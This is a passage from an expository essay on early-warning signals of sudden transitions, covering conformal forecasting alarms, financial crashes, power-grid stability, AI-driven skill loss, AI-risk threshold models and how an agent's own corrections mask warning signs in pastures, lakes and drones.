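Ordinary forecasts also contain errors, especially when they look far ahead. On a standard equation for chaotic waves, the operator's error was 0.3 per cent one step ahead and 40 per cent 20 steps ahead. The alarm level therefore has to allow for the errors that are normal for a forecast of that length. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues set it by conformal prediction, which compares a new error with errors from calibration cases, here forecasts from periods before any threshold.

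Suppose an agent will accept false alarms in at most a share α of its forecasts. With unlimited calibration data, it could set the alarm just above a share 1 − α of the calibration errors. With only n cases, it must add a safety margin:

ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

Here δ is the accepted risk that the calibration sample is misleading. The alarm level must exceed a share 1 − α + ε of the calibration errors. For α = 0.07, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the margin ε is 0.043, so the alarm level must exceed 97.3 per cent of those errors. With fewer than 377 cases, ε is larger than α and no alarm level can satisfy the guarantee.

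The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed shifts, and it applies to each forecast separately, so false alarms still add up when an agent forecasts often. It also assumes that new forecasts come from the same conditions as the calibration cases, but a system under a rising driver is moving away from those conditions. A harmless change that is new to the network could therefore also set off the alarm, although Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues report that the method avoided false alarms in a system without a tipping point.

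### Simulated clouds and wings

For their climate test, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues used a simplified model of stratocumulus, the low cloud that covers large areas of ocean and reflects sunlight. As carbon dioxide rises in the model, the cloud suddenly breaks up, and it does not return immediately when carbon dioxide falls. The operator checked its forecasts only against conservation of mass. In the test run they present, the operator forecast the loss of cloud 2.45 years ahead with a timing error of 0.03 years, or about 11 days.

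The other main test simulated air flowing past a wing as the wing tilted steadily upward. The pattern of vortices behind the wing changes first, and later the wing stalls and loses lift. The physical law in this test was that air flowing into any small region must also flow out. The operator forecast both transitions. It also forecast stall after training only on data from before the vortex change, and transitions in a more turbulent flow than it had trained on. Two simpler networks also often succeeded, but did much worse in the more turbulent flow.

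These results are impressive, but they all come from simulations. The wing tests used two-dimensional flow at Reynolds numbers of 1,000 and 5,000, whereas an airliner's wing operates in the tens of millions. The Reynolds number compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity, and high values usually mean turbulence. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues note that lift tends to fall more gradually at stall when the number is this low. The tolerated false-alarm rate also varied, from 0.07 for the clouds to 0.11 or 0.14 in the wing tests with unfamiliar conditions. That setting affects when the alarm is raised, so a real forecaster would have to choose it in advance.

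The method needs some reliable physical law, though not a complete set of equations. In tests on a chaotic model of the atmosphere, it still worked when the law's constants were slightly wrong. This requirement suits machines and fluids better than fisheries. Next year's fish stock equals this year's plus the young that join, minus deaths and catches, but managers rarely measure the number of young fish or natural deaths well enough to show that a forecast breaks this accounting rule.

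### No data from beyond the threshold

Every approach here has to make up for the lack of observations from beyond the real system's threshold. Suppose an agent has seen the pasture's plants settle at 8.89, 7.32 and 5.84 under grazing pressures of 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5. A quadratic curve through these three points predicts 5.1 at a pressure of 2.7, but the true value is 0.42 because the pasture collapses at 2.604. The agent could not detect this error from the curve's fit to the data, and a more flexible model could make the same mistake.

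The classifiers train on simulated thresholds in place of observed ones, so they depend on the real system resembling something in the training library. TipPFN can use earlier shifts in near-identical systems, where these exist. The recurrent neural operator needs no examples of a shift, but it detects only that its own forecasts are about to become unreliable. It cannot show what state would follow or whether the system could return from it. The warning may still be a good reason for an agent to slow down, since acting is risky when the agent can no longer forecast the consequences, even if no threshold is near.

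### What would a fair test look like?

Every test described above used simulations or existing records. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes call prospective validation a critical challenge for the field. It means issuing forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. In a fair test, the forecaster would first commit to the network, the data preparation, the alarm level and the definition of a shift. It would then publish, for each system, the probability of a shift within a stated period. Most of the systems should have no shift coming, in roughly their natural proportion, because the share of alarms that prove correct depends on how common shifts are.

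The choice of score also matters. Du Plessis and colleagues recommend informedness, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (counted as 1 or 0). The alarm in the previous section's base-rate example, with 80 per cent detection and 20 per cent false alarms, has a respectable informedness of 0.6. But if one system in a hundred will shift and the forecaster gives a probability of 100 per cent after an alarm and 0 per cent otherwise, the Brier score is 0.20, about 20 times worse than the 0.0099 from always forecasting 1 per cent. Converting the alarms into correct probabilities lowers the score to 0.0097, barely better than the constant forecast. A network should have to beat that forecast, and also simple rules based on the driver or the system's average condition.

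The test would also need enough shifts. If a method caught 16 out of 20, the 95 per cent interval for its detection rate would run from 56 to 94 per cent, and at one shift per hundred systems it would take about 2,000 systems to produce those 20. That is feasible for laboratory populations or fleets of machines but impossible for the Atlantic. In at least some of the systems, nobody should act on the forecasts, because a prevented shift would look the same as a false alarm. An agent that manages many similar machines could start such a test now by recording its forecasts for machines whose loss would do little harm, before relying on its forecasts for the others.

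## Do the methods carry over to markets, power grids and societies?

Slowing down can give a warning only if something pulls a system back to a stable state and a driver gradually weakens that pull. In a clear lake, rooted plants provide the pull. In human systems, the pull is often harder to identify, and a threshold may not exist.

| System | State variable | Driver | Restoring force | Is there a threshold? |
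|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share market | Price | Perhaps borrowing or interest rates | Traders who buy what looks cheap | Unproven |
| Power grid | Voltages and generator angles | Power carried | Electrical forces and automatic controls | Yes, from known physics |
| Car market | Share of interest in electric cars | Their price and quality | Habit and existing infrastructure | Plausible |
| Human skill | Skill and reliance on AI | AI capability | Practice | Only in a model |

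### Financial markets

Some traders buy shares when the price falls below what they think the shares are worth, and sell when it rises above. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, simulated a market in which these traders compete with others who follow the crowd. The price p changes at the rate

dp/dt = βp[F(v − p) + Nx]

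Here v is the shares' underlying value, F is the trading power of traders who watch that value, and N is the trading power of the crowd. The crowd's mood x runs from −1 (all pessimists) to 1 (all optimists), and β sets how fast the price adjusts. The price settles at v + (N/F)x.

In a market model, optimistic traders turn pessimistic at a rate proportional to the share of pessimists, and pessimistic traders turn optimistic at a rate proportional to the share of optimists. The two flows cancel on average, so mood changes by chance, and the price can collapse without any driver crossing a threshold. The standard indicators gave no consistent warning of these collapses, as with other purely random shifts.

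Guttal and colleagues examined three American and two European share indices before major crashes, including the Dow Jones before those of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. Lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) showed little or no trend, but variance rose strongly. They concluded that crashes are probably noise-induced, with shocks that grow stronger over time.

Rising variance would then be the useful signal. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 episodes of strongly rising variability. Nine preceded a crash or a smaller economic crisis, and seven were false alarms. But one of the nine ended in May 1927, more than two years before the 1929 crash. Another began in December 1995, more than four years before the 2000 crash, and an investor who sold on that signal would have missed most of the boom.

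Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, found one partial exception. They tested AC1 in six series before four crises, using records of 200 and 500 trading days, which made 12 tests. AC1 rose significantly only before the 1987 crash (p = 0.045), and only in the 200-day record. It fell in the 500-day record. This is very weak evidence of slowing, because 12 independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive 46 per cent of the time.

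The theory may also fit prices badly. Diks and colleagues point out that standard models treat a share's underlying value as a random walk, in which each change adds to the last and nothing pulls the value back. Subtracting a trailing average of the last w prices from a pure random walk leaves residuals with

AC1 = 2(w − 2)/(2w − 1)

For a 20-day average this is 0.92. An analyst could mistake that for a sign that the market is close to a threshold, although the process has neither a threshold nor a restoring force.

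Daily data might be too coarse to show warning signals. Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong (2018), in *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, studied the exchange rates of the Australian dollar and the Swiss franc against the yen. They counted a signal only when AC1, variance and slow fluctuations rose together and ended at high values. Signals found in readings 15 or 30 seconds apart mostly became unreliable or vanished when the readings were more than about two minutes apart. However, Guttal and colleagues tried one-minute share data and still found no slowing.

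The currency signals had some predictive value. Wen and colleagues defined a large move as one in the top 5 per cent. Such moves were more likely after a recent signal than without one, by a factor ranging from 1.7 for AC1 to 11.9 for variance. Large price moves tend to cluster, so high variance would predict more of them even in a market with no threshold. Wen and colleagues also tuned their settings on the same data they used to calculate these ratios.

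Cryptocurrency markets have a clearer feedback loop. Traders borrow to enlarge their bets, and when the price falls far enough, the exchange automatically sells their holdings, which pushes the price down further. On 10 October 2025, after an unexpected tariff announcement, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of these leveraged positions within hours.

*Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) compared that crash with six others in bitcoin futures, using 39 combinations of settings for each. The price's AC1 rose significantly in at least two thirds of the combinations before five of the crashes, but in only 10 per cent before the October 2025 crash and 3 per cent before another tariff shock in February 2025. Before the October crash, the signal appeared instead in measures of borrowing and order flow. Before a crash in August 2024, the pattern was nearly the reverse.

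Garcia Seuma suggests that slowing precedes crashes that build up over days but not those caused by sudden news. That makes sense, but the idea came from the same seven crashes and still has to be tested on new ones. Even the positive results are weak. Before the August 2024 crash, the median Kendall's τ for the price's AC1 was only 0.05, where 0 means no trend.

Variance in the balance between aggressive buying and selling fell before all six crashes with data, and a comparison with 300 ordinary periods suggests that this was not chance. But in two of the six, the fall was within the ordinary range, so this measure would not reliably warn of any single crash. *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) tested slowing in the trades of small investors and found that it predicted changes in market behaviour hardly better than chance, with AUC scores of 0.504 to 0.560.

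Rising variance is too common to establish that a threshold exists. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show warning signals although they have no critical transitions. For now, an agent trading in a market should treat rising variance as a sign of larger shocks and reduce its exposure to them, without inferring that a threshold is near.

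### When traders hear the warning

A warning about a market can change the market. The investor George Soros calls the two-way influence between people's beliefs and events "reflexivity". In *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (2014), he credits earlier versions of the idea to several thinkers, including the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies.

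The price equation above shows how this could work. Suppose that v = 100 and N/F = 50. If 70 per cent of the crowd are optimists, x = 0.4 and the price settles at 120. Then someone publishes a crash warning, and a tenth of the crowd switch from optimism to pessimism. x falls to 0.2 and the price to 110, even though the underlying business has not changed. Others may take the fall as confirmation of the warning and sell too.

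A warning can also prevent the crash it predicts, if traders respond by borrowing less. A record of published warnings therefore can't show how accurate the warnings would have been if nobody had reacted.

Diks and colleagues give this as one reason slowing may be harder to detect in markets than in nature. Keeping the warning private would not entirely solve the problem for a large trading agent, because its own sales would still lower the price. The problem also extends beyond finance, since a warning about a fish stock could lead fishing crews to catch what is left.

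### Power grids

A grid is the most promising of these systems because engineers know its equations. Consider one generator feeding a large grid through a line that can carry at most M. The generator's rotor runs ahead of the grid's rotation by an angle θ, and the power it delivers is M sin θ. At a steady angle this equals the power P supplied by the turbine:

P = M sin θ

For any P below M there are two solutions, a stable one below 90 degrees and an unstable one above. The driver is P, the power carried. As it rises, the two solutions approach each other and meet in a fold at P = M.

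The restoring force for a small change in angle is M cos θ, or √(M² − P²). It falls from 87 per cent of M when the line carries half its limit to 31 per cent when it carries 95 per cent. A heavy rotor swings around its stable angle like a pendulum. As the force weakens, the swings become wider and slower, but the time they take to die away depends on friction and other damping and hardly changes until very near the threshold.

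How much the variance rises near the limit therefore depends heavily on which quantity is measured. For random shocks of constant strength, the variance of the angle is inversely proportional to the restoring force, so it grows 2.8-fold between 50 and 95 per cent of the limit. If the line loses no power and the voltages at its two ends are equal, the voltage halfway along it is proportional to cos(θ/2). The variance of this voltage grows more, about 14-fold over the same range, because a given swing in angle changes the voltage more when the line is heavily loaded.

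More detailed simulations also suggest that voltage is worth monitoring. *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (2013) found that AC1 rose early enough to be useful in only a few variables, but that voltage variance rose substantially with load. *Identifying System-Wide Early Warning Signs of Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (2016) found that rotor angles and generator speeds usually gave signals too weak to act on, and that some places in the network gave none. *Critical slowing-down as indicator of approach to the loss of stability* (2013) found that a single pattern of motion dominates close to collapse, so a likely reason for the weak or missing signals is that some sensors barely register this pattern.

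Results from real sensors are less encouraging. In *TokaMind for Power Grid*, Wu, Lee and Chen (2026) adapted a neural network, first trained on measurements from a fusion experiment, to recognise severe disturbances in a set of 500 recorded by 13 American data providers. When they used trends in AC1 to label events as severe, the F1 score was only about 0.34. They could not properly align the data from before each disturbance because the records did not give its exact start.

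They then used slowing to decide when to trust the network. The system automatically classified the 63 per cent of events with the highest slowing scores and sent the rest to people for review. F1 was 0.750 on the automatic cases, compared with 0.696 on all cases. This could be useful, but any measure that filters out difficult cases will raise the score on those that remain. The result does not show that slowing predicts blackouts, because the system judged disturbances that had already been recorded.

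The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows that monitoring only one kind of stability can be misleading. Two large oscillations crossed the European grid in the half hour before the collapse. According to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), Spanish operators cut exports to France and connected 11 more transmission lines to damp the oscillations. The extra lines helped, but they also worsened the excessively high voltages that were a root cause of the blackout.

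The collapse then spread as protection systems shut generators down. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes how each generator that shut down stopped absorbing reactive power (the part of the electrical flow that helps set voltage), so the voltage at neighbouring plants rose and more of them shut down. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) finds that the voltage problems stayed largely within Spain and Portugal, while the later frequency disturbances spread across continental Europe.

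Protective equipment disconnects a generator when the voltage passes a set limit, so a grid can cross this kind of threshold without its recovery from disturbances slowing first. An agent running a grid should calculate its distance from such limits directly, since engineers choose the settings and can look them up. An agent that had watched only how fast oscillations died away would have concluded that connecting the lines had made the grid safer.

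### Societies and new technologies

Few records of social change are long, frequent and consistent enough for these methods. Some of the better data concern technology adoption, where people may want the shift. Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist, and two colleagues studied views of car adverts on a British website from 2018 to 2023. The share of views going to electric cars jumped after events such as fuel price rises, then fell back more slowly as the years passed. AC1 and variance also rose. The researchers took these changes as a sign that the dominance of petrol and diesel cars was becoming less stable.

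The slower return is more persuasive than the rise in variance, because the variance of a small share tends to grow as the share grows, whether or not there is a threshold. The record also covers only about five years and measures views of car adverts rather than purchases.

Records of older societies are longer but cruder. Marten Scheffer and colleagues found signs of slowing recovery from disturbances in yearly building activity before several upheavals in the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest. But building activity is an indirect measure of a society's stability, and nobody can repeat the history with the supposed driver held constant.

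### Could AI make human skill collapse?

People who hand a task to AI get less practice at it. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turned this concern into a model with a threshold. Human skill H and the share of tasks delegated to AI, D, both run from 0 to 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at a rate that depends on their existing skill and on how many tasks they still do, and they forget in proportion to how much they delegate. The small number ε lets someone with no skill start learning again. In the second, K is the capability of AI. People delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate, and δ is the strength of this social effect.

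For any K below 1, the model has two stable states: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. Suppose α = β = 0.05 and γ = δ = 0.5, which are within the ranges that Park and colleagues explored. Ignoring ε, the ridge between the two states lies at these points:

| AI capability K | Skill at ridge | Delegation at ridge | Recovery rate of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
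| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.075 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.025 |

As AI improves, the ridge approaches the fully skilled state, so a smaller burst of delegation can start a collapse. The fully skilled state loses stability only at K = 1.

Park and colleagues put the practical threshold lower, at about 0.85, based on simulations with 100 people and random variation. Average final skill was above 0.80 for K below 0.80, but only 0.594 at K = 0.85 and 0.162 at K = 0.90. They define the threshold as the point where final skill falls most steeply. Any curve that drops has a steepest point, so this definition would give a value even without a real threshold.

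The value also depends on where people start. The simulated population begins with an average skill of 0.8 and delegates 10 per cent of its tasks. In the table above, that is already on the wrong side of the ridge at K = 0.85, although a population that delegated nothing would keep its skill. (The simulations also limit AI to 70 per cent of tasks, which the table leaves out.)

They propose watching for slowing and rising variance in measures of human skill. This would probably fail in their model, because skill recovers from a small direct disturbance at a rate of about 0.05 whatever the value of K. The recovery rate of delegation does fall steadily as K rises, but with the values used here, delegation recovers more slowly than skill only at K = 0.9, past their threshold. A better measure would be how quickly people return to doing tasks themselves after a period of heavy AI use.

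#### What the data can support

Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate β to four earlier studies. In one, students who had used GPT-4 freely for four sessions scored 17 per cent lower than others on an exam without it. In another, doctors' detection of precancerous growths fell by 21 per cent when they lost AI help after 12 weeks. The other two concerned drivers who rely on satellite navigation and pilots who rely on autopilot. For each study they calculated

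β = −ln(1 − decline)/time

This is the formula for simple exponential decay, which has no threshold. It also fits one number with one parameter, so the fit could not have failed.

Their larger test used mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Internet use was the proxy for delegation. The model explained 94.6 per cent of the variation with three parameters, and it scored better than simpler alternatives on a measure that penalises extra parameters. That comparison may be biased in the model's favour, because the equation also needs a starting skill for each country and the count of three does not appear to include these.

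More seriously, this test used only the first equation and took delegation as given. For any fixed level of delegation, that equation has only one stable state. The two stable states arise because low skill leads to more delegation, which lowers skill further, and the test left this feedback out. So a good fit is at most evidence about learning and forgetting. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not support the threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis".

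Their claim that the loss would be practically irreversible also needs correcting. They say that if AI disappeared, a population with no skill would need about 2,000 units of time to reach a skill of 0.5. But solving their equation with their values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01) gives about 92. Relearning starts slowly and speeds up as skill returns.

The model still has strong hysteresis because the dependent state remains stable however far AI capability falls. To escape it, someone would have to reduce delegation directly. In the simulations at K = 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. That is still a severe loss of skill, but regular practice would be worthwhile even if skill declined smoothly.

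A real test would vary people's access to AI, then remove it and measure how much skill they recover. If people who had lost more than a certain amount of skill failed to recover under the same conditions as those who had lost less and did recover, that would be evidence of a ridge.

### Thresholds in theories of AI risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed a broader version of this concern. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI, including damage to economic and political institutions, could gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event caused an irreversible collapse. Discussions of existential risk from AI often focus instead on a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

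This resembles the overgrazed pasture, which eventually cannot survive a drought it once could have. The hypothesis gives a reason to consider harms together instead of approving each one because it is small. But it does not specify a measurable state variable or show where a threshold lies, and harms can also accumulate without a threshold. An agent could not test for slowing recovery until someone had decided what to measure and established what normally restores it.

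Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models AI failures mathematically as fold catastrophes. A system has a safe state until some quantity *a* passes a critical value, and then it jumps to a harmful one. Perrier argues that, under certain conditions, the probability of a very large loss nearly equals the probability of crossing the threshold. If so, keeping *a* below its critical value would be enough to control the worst risks.

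Perrier assumes the threshold from the outset, and the example does not support the argument. It uses the landscape

V(x) = x³ − ax

whose only valley floor is at x = √(a/3). This exists only when a is positive, so a stable state appears as a rises past zero, whereas the argument needs a safe state to disappear. The new state also starts at x = 0 and moves away gradually. If the loss equals x, a loss of 10 requires a = 300, so crossing the threshold could be far more likely than suffering a large loss.

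A different landscape might avoid these problems, but it would still need a measurable driver. Perrier suggests that the driver, *a*, could stand for computing power, the intensity of attacks or how agentic a system is, but doesn't choose among them.

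## What happens to the signs when the agent's own actions shape them?

The warning methods measure how a system recovers on its own. An agent in charge of a pasture, a fishery or a drone pushes the system back toward a target, which makes recovery look faster. The agent's readings therefore describe the closed loop (the system together with the agent that observes and acts on it), which can look healthy even when the system itself is close to collapse.

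### A correction that hides the threshold

Take the pasture at c = 2.6, just short of its collapse at 2.604. The dense state is at V = 5, and the recovery rate is only 0.038. An agent now reseeds whenever the plants fall below 5 and mows whenever they rise above it, at a rate of 0.5 times the deviation:

dV/dt = V(1 − V/10) − 2.6V²/(1 + V²) − 0.5(V − 5)

The correction is zero at V = 5, so the dense state stays where it was, but the slope there changes from −0.038 to −0.538. By the earlier formulas, AC1 falls from 0.96 to 0.58 and the variance falls from 13 s² to 0.93 s². An unmanaged pasture would have the same AC1 and variance at a grazing pressure of about 1.83.

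| Pasture | Recovery rate | AC1 | Variance | Sudden loss of plants that tips it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2.6, no correction | 0.038 | 0.96 | 13 s² | 9% |
| c = 2.6, correction of at most 0.1 | 0.538 | 0.58 | 0.93 s² | 27% |
| c = 2.6, unlimited correction | 0.538 | 0.58 | 0.93 s² | none |
| c = 1.83, no correction | 0.538 | 0.58 | 0.93 s² | 81% |

How much safer the pasture really is depends on how large a correction the agent can make. With no limit, the overgrazed state disappears and the pasture recovers from any drought, though the agent might have to plant up to 2.5 units of vegetation per unit of time, half the normal stock. If it can plant only 0.1, small fluctuations look exactly the same as they do with no limit, but a drought that kills 27 per cent of the plants causes a collapse. In either case, if a budget cut or a software fault stops the correction, the ridge is again only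 9 per cent away.

The correction can even keep the pasture dense past its threshold. At c = 2.7, an unmanaged pasture has no dense state, but the agent's planting holds the vegetation at 4.82. AC1 is 0.60, barely higher than before. If the planting stops, the vegetation falls below 1 within about 17 units of time, even without a drought.

The agent's own effort gives a clearer warning here. At c = 2.6, planting and mowing cancel out on average. At c = 2.7, the agent has to plant about 0.09 units more than it mows per unit of time, indefinitely. If its limit is 0.1, it is using nine tenths of its capacity, and the pasture will collapse at about c = 2.71. An agent should therefore record how much effort it takes to keep the system normal, as well as the system's apparent condition.

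### Taking the correction out of the reading

An agent that knows the exact rate of its correction can subtract it from the measured recovery rate to get the natural rate, 0.538 − 0.5 = 0.038. But this is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors can ruin the estimate. If the correction really acts at a rate of 0.6, the agent will measure 0.638, subtract 0.5 and get 0.138, more than three times the true value. Sampling error is just as serious. With 50 observations, the standard error on an AC1 of 0.58 is about 0.11, and errors of that size would put the natural recovery rate between 0.26, which is fairly safe, and −0.14, which is past the threshold. The agent would need about 400 observations to distinguish c = 2.6 from c = 2.5 while the correction is acting.

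If the agent doesn't know how strongly its corrections act, more data of the same kind will not help it work out the system's natural recovery rate. A natural rate of 0.038 with a correction of 0.5 produces the same fluctuations as a natural rate of 0.438 with a correction of 0.1, because both pairs add up to 0.538. A log of the agent's actions doesn't help either, because under a fixed rule each action is a multiple of the deviation that prompted it.

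The agent has to vary something, and it could do so by halving the correction for a while. This would lower the measured rate from 0.538 to 0.288. Since halving the correction lowers the rate by 0.25, removing the other half should leave 0.038. The agent can make this estimate without switching the correction off, which would be dangerous at c = 2.6, but it has to assume that nothing else changed between the two periods.

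Or the agent could keep its rule and add small test disturbances, planting or mowing a little extra according to a coin toss. Because these extra actions don't depend on the state of the plants, the agent can tell their effect apart from natural recovery. It can estimate both by regressing each observation on the previous observation and the previous action. This fails if the agent disturbs a part of the system that has no effect on the part that is slowing, as the laser experiment described earlier shows.

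Both methods use up some of the safety margin, so it is best to start them while the system is healthy. Starting early also gives the agent healthy readings to compare later ones with.

### Damaged drones

The best evidence that a warning can remain detectable under active control comes from small drones. In *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues clipped a quadcopter's propellers in steps and looked for slowing in its flight data. PNAS published the study in July 2026 as *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*.

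The drone's software runs its control loop 1,000 times a second and corrects so well that damage is hard to see in the flight path. With 10 per cent damage to one propeller, the drone followed its course almost as closely as when intact. At 15 per cent it occasionally lost control in demanding manoeuvres, and at about 30 per cent it did so consistently, climbing away while its rotor speeds swung wildly.

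The failure comes from both the weakened rotor and the control loop. A damaged propeller vibrates, the vibration contaminates the accelerometer readings, and the controller overreacts to them. Delays add to the problem, because a correction based on old information may push the wrong way. Delays can also destabilize the pasture. If the agent at c = 2.6 acted on measurements more than about 3.3 time units old, its corrections would produce growing swings, creating a threshold that the unmanaged pasture doesn't have.

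The study included 247 autonomous flights of about a minute each: 50 with no damage, 105 with 10 per cent damage to one propeller and 92 with 15 per cent. The drone hovered, circled, or flew between the corners of an imaginary box, sometimes in wind from a large fan. The researchers took each rotor's speed, subtracted a moving average of three readings (0.006 seconds), and calculated AC1 in sliding windows of 300 readings (0.6 seconds). They chose rotor speed because it reflects the controller's output and moves the drone, so it captures the interaction between controller and drone.

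To compare damage levels, they took the median AC1 of each rotor on each flight. The probability of superiority is the chance that a randomly chosen median from the damaged flights is higher than one from the undamaged flights, with ties counting as half. This is the same quantity as the AUC scores in earlier sections, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Damage | Probability of superiority (95% interval) | Typical rise in AC1 | Rise relative to the spread of undamaged flights |
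|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59 (0.54–0.63) | 0.006 | 0.26 |
| 15% | 0.76 (0.72–0.80) | 0.027 | 1.14 |

(The spread is the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the values.)

At 15 per cent damage the signal is useful, because the typical rise is larger than the normal spread. At 10 per cent the rise is real on average but would be little help in judging any single flight. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats the four rotors of one drone on one flight as independent. But all 247 flights ended without a crash, so the data leave out some of the worst moments at 15 per cent damage, and the true effect may be larger.

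A second drone shows how much the threshold depends on the controller. It had a human pilot and simpler software that relied less on the accelerometer, and it could still hover at 55 per cent damage. It was also lighter, at 283 grams against the first drone's 494, but van Beers and colleagues attribute most of the difference in threshold to the software. The second drone's AC1 also rose with damage over 120 flights.

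They acknowledge that, like the methods described earlier, this one doesn't show how far the system is from the threshold and needs a reference from healthy operation. It also doesn't identify the cause of the instability, so it is hard to know from the indicator alone how to prevent a failure. Finding an informative variable to measure is still an open problem for many systems.

#### Slowing or shaking?

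Vibration could also explain the result. Damaged propellers shake the drone, and a change in how it shakes could raise AC1 even if recovery had not slowed. A follow-up study, *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, 2026), simulated a drone whose damaged rotor lost thrust but did not vibrate. AC1 still rose with the damage, which makes this explanation less likely.

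The follow-up also simulated a pole balancing on a moving cart and strengthened the force that topples it, with 100 runs at each setting. When the force doubled from its normal value, the median AC1 rose from 0.74 to 0.79, but the average error in the pole's angle stayed below 0.003 radians, so someone who judged the controller only by the angle would have had little reason to worry. At three times the normal force, the pole fell in 98 per cent of runs.

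In real flights, what AC1 could reveal depended on how the drone was flying. The team flew five hovering flights and five figure-of-eight flights at each of three levels of damage. When one rotor had lost about 15 per cent of its thrust, AC1 looked no different from a healthy drone's during hovering, but it did differ during the figure-of-eight. At 21.5 per cent, AC1 rose in both, and all five figure-of-eight flights ended in a crash or included uncontrolled climbs.

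Van Beers and colleagues conclude that relaxed operation can reveal whether demanding operation will be dangerous. That holds for their simulations and for the heavier damage, but not for the lighter damage. An agent that does only easy tasks may get reassuring readings that do not apply to hard ones, so it has reason to include some moderately demanding tasks in its tests.

The follow-up also relies less on trial and error. It derives the smoothing window from how fast the controller normally acts, and makes the AC1 window at least eight times as long. An agent usually knows its own control speed, so it could choose these settings before looking at the results.

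Neither study shows that AC1 is the best warning available. In the follow-up, the researchers estimated the loss of thrust from how much faster the damaged rotor had to spin to keep the drone hovering. This is the same sort of evidence as the extra planting in the pasture, and interpreting it doesn't require a theory of slowing down. Rotor speed would miss faults that make the loop unstable without requiring more thrust, such as a growing delay, so it and AC1 could complement each other.

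### When control itself makes a system more fragile

In the cases so far, the correction hid a danger but created one only when it came late. Some kinds of control also bring the threshold closer. *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) simulated managers who tried to keep yields steady from year to year in a lake, a fishery and a rangeland. All three systems left their desirable state under less pressure than when the managers let yields vary.

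In the lake model, based on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, the water stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enters each year. A sewage plant manager adjusts the plant's discharge to cancel the effects of recent shocks. This reduces fluctuations lasting less than about six years but increases longer ones, and the lake leaves its clear state at a lower phosphorus load. Slow fluctuations are more likely to push the system into a different state because they act in one direction for longer.

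Engineers call this trade-off the waterbed effect, because pushing variance down at some frequencies makes it rise at others. In a linear system, the sum of the logarithm of the variance over all frequencies stays constant. With yearly data, fluctuations with periods shorter than about six years make up roughly 70 per cent of the frequency range. Halving the variance across that part would multiply it about fivefold, on average, across the remaining 30 per cent. Carpenter and colleagues note that no equally complete theory exists for nonlinear systems such as lakes, so they relied on simulations.

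The fish population also collapsed at a lower harvest rate when the manager smoothed the catch. Smoothing slightly increased the average catch, which explains part of the effect, but the population still collapsed earlier in a version where the manager smoothed only the environmental shocks. On the rangeland, managers controlled woody plants to keep the amount of grass steady, and the grass disappeared at a stocking level it would otherwise have survived. When they instead suppressed the slow fluctuations and let the fast ones grow, grass stayed plentiful at every stocking level in the simulations.

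This last result explains why the pasture correction behaved differently. The correction reduces the variance of the slowest swings by a factor of about 200 and has little effect on the fastest, so it makes the pasture safer while it lasts. An agent ordered to deliver the same yield every year would do the opposite. The correction also avoids the waterbed effect because it acts instantly, which a manager working from last year's data cannot do.

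These three models are simple, and Carpenter and colleagues say that their conclusions rest on a limited family of models. Still, the mechanism is well understood in linear control, and Holling's African ranchers had similar trouble with steady grazing. A manager who suppresses variance also loses it as a warning and, by keeping the system within a narrow range, learns little about how it behaves outside that range.

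### Using the warning as a speed limit

An agent could also keep the pasture permanently close to the threshold by following the warning too literally, even if the warning works perfectly. Suppose it adds animals whenever AC1 is below 0.9 and removes them whenever AC1 is above 0.9. The system will settle at about c = 2.57, where a drought that kills 22 per cent of the plants causes a collapse.

People can produce the same pattern without intending to. In 2016, the mathematician Chris Bauch and colleagues modelled old-growth forest in Oregon, both alone and together with the people who decide whether to protect it. In the combined model, support for conservation grew when the forest looked threatened and faded when it looked safe. This could keep the forest close to collapse indefinitely, a condition they call "doomed to criticality".

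People also weakened the forest's warning signals by stepping in when it declined. The remaining signals were ambiguous, because they could precede either a new era of conservation or the collapse of both the forest and the conservation movement.

*Variance-based control of regime shifts* (2014) explores a controller that deliberately lets a system drift toward a threshold, restores stability when variance rises, and then lets it drift again. The drift may have benefits, but the controller has to detect the danger in time on every cycle, and it might not, for the many reasons given in earlier sections. A rule that directly limits grazing to well below the suspected threshold doesn't depend on detecting the danger each time.

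### Watching the actors

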